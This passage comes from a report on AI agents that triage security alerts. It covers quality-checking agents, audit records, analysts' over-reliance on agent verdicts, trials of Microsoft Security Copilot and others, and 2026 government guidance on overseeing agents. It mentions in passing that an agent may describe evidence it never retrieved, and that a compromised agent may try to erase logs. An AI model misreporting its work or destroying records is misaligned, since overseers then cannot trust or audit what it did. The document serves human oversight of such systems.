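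A quality agent could read every closed alert, which people can't. It would be good at finding skipped steps, such as a triage agent's failure to look up the clerk's earlier logins. It would be less reliable at catching a wrong conclusion when the triage agent had followed every step, especially if both agents used similar models. Google has published no results, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes such an agent catches.

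*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026), by researchers at Panasonic, tests a related idea, in which a model grades the reports that analysts write about alerts. The researchers built a checklist from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its items include whether the conclusion is clear, whether the next steps are specific and whether the report explains the effect on the business. With the checklist, the model's ratings matched the views of veteran practitioners better than ratings from existing model-based methods did. But the model receives only the report, without the logs, so it could give a high grade to a clear, well-argued report that wrongly says an attack was harmless.

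A team can test a quality agent the same way it tests a triage agent, by giving it some closures it knows are wrong. Without this test, adding a second agent may make the team more confident in the closures without making them more accurate.

### Records for an investigator

If the agent closes the alert on the payroll clerk's login and the theft is discovered three months later, an investigator would need the original alert, the versions of the model and prompt, every search with its raw results, and the verdict. The raw results matter because the logs may no longer exist, and because they show whether the agent found the forwarding rule and ignored it or never searched for it. The agent's written explanation isn't a reliable substitute, since the model may describe evidence it never retrieved.

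The university's agent keeps nearly all of this, storing each message, tool call and raw response along with the model and prompt version. The researchers compared these records with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets. For 26 tickets, the analyst had deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty. Somebody who later read only the ticket would not know that the agent had expressed uncertainty, so an organisation should keep the agent's draft as well as the final report.

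Analysts at the university also wanted evidence they could check quickly. At first the agent reported search results as text, and the analysts were reluctant to use them even when they were correct. The researchers then had ordinary software take screenshots of the original pages. The text-only model could not invent these images. Analysts became much more willing to use the agent, and 90% of the later tickets kept at least some of its screenshots. An analyst can use screenshots to confirm what an agent found, but not to tell whether it missed a search it should have made.

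An intruder who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. They also acknowledge that complete records of what agents do can be so large and repetitive that the important parts are hard to find.

### Analysts who agree too readily

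Automation bias is relying too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that a system didn't flag. A wrong "harmless" verdict makes an analyst more likely to commit an error of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy. This wasn't enough in Bono's trial, where Bono correctly told analysts that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts on their emails were right, but they still missed far more of the wrongly cleared emails than analysts without the agent did.

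The agent nevertheless made the analysts more accurate on average. When it correctly called an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 65% for those who worked without it. At these rates, if an agent calls 100 emails harmless and is wrong about five, its verdicts raise the analysts' accuracy from about 66% to 84%, but they also raise the expected number of missed attacks from 0.9 to 2.3. A company that measured only accuracy would not notice the extra missed attacks.

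Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails an agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with the agent and reviewing them takes time. This is reasonable for everyday triage, but if nobody reads those emails, the company again has no labels for missed attacks. It could have someone review a random sample of them without seeing the agent's verdict.

The university study also suggests that analysts do more than approve whatever an agent writes. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. However, the agent called 38 tickets harmless, and analysts closed none of them as malicious. The agent may have been right every time, but the researchers caution that the analysts had read its reasoning and so were not independent judges. Even if independent reviewers confirmed all 38 verdicts, the miss rate among such tickets could still be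 as high as about 8% under the 3/n rule.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. If analysts decided first on every alert, they would lose much of the time the agent saves, so deciding first makes more sense for a sample of alerts or for decisions with serious consequences.

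### Trials of analysts working with AI

Controlled trials have mostly measured whether AI makes analysts faster and more accurate. In Bono's trial, analysts who skipped emails the agent had labelled harmless found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That was on the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes. When Bono assumed that the agent had 80% precision and recall, and that 20% of emails were malicious, the figure fell to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

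Microsoft had earlier tested Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues had participants summarise an incident, analyse a script, write an incident report and work out how to respond. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 security professionals, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive the assistant.

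Newcomers seemed to gain more than experienced analysts:

| Participants | Increase in speed | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New to the profession | 26% | 44% |
| Experienced | 22% | 7% |

The first row comes from Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* and the second from Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. Random assignment makes these results stronger evidence than most companies' estimates of hours saved, though Microsoft sells the product. But readers can't tell from averages like these what analysts did when the assistant was wrong. Bono's trial shows that accuracy can improve even while people miss more attacks.

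An assistant can also help without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes one that suggests relevant background information for an alert. In a study with non-experts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time to check an alert fell by 24%. People might be less likely to over-rely on such an assistant because they still have to reach their own conclusion, but its suggestions could also distract them from the important evidence.

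There is less research on confidence scores, which several of the deployed agents attach to their verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there are few studies of how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on agents is the non-binding joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries published on 1 May 2026. The agencies want an agent's designers or operators, rather than the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. They advise against letting an agent take high-impact actions without approval, and recommend regular audits that combine human review with automated log analysis.

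The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Applied strictly, this would rule out many of the deployments in the earlier sections, because security logs are sensitive and containment can be disruptive. The agencies set no acceptable miss rate or sample size. They acknowledge that the results of current agent tests can change with small changes in wording, and that the tests only partly reflect real conditions.

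In separate guidance, also from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate is more positive about AI in security operations. It lists over-reliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks, tells organisations to check AI output against evidence, and asks for human approval of actions that change systems. One of its scenarios describes a SOC that gradually comes to trust an AI platform to suppress false positives. The scenario doesn't mention anyone checking the suppressed alerts for missed attacks, and without that check the trust could be misplaced.

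The US guidance on AI and cybersecurity is still a draft. The preliminary Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) applies NIST's existing cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The second area is the most relevant to triage agents. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. By mid-November NIST had renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page ("SI" means "Super Intelligence") still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

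In October 2026, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents caused by AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents.
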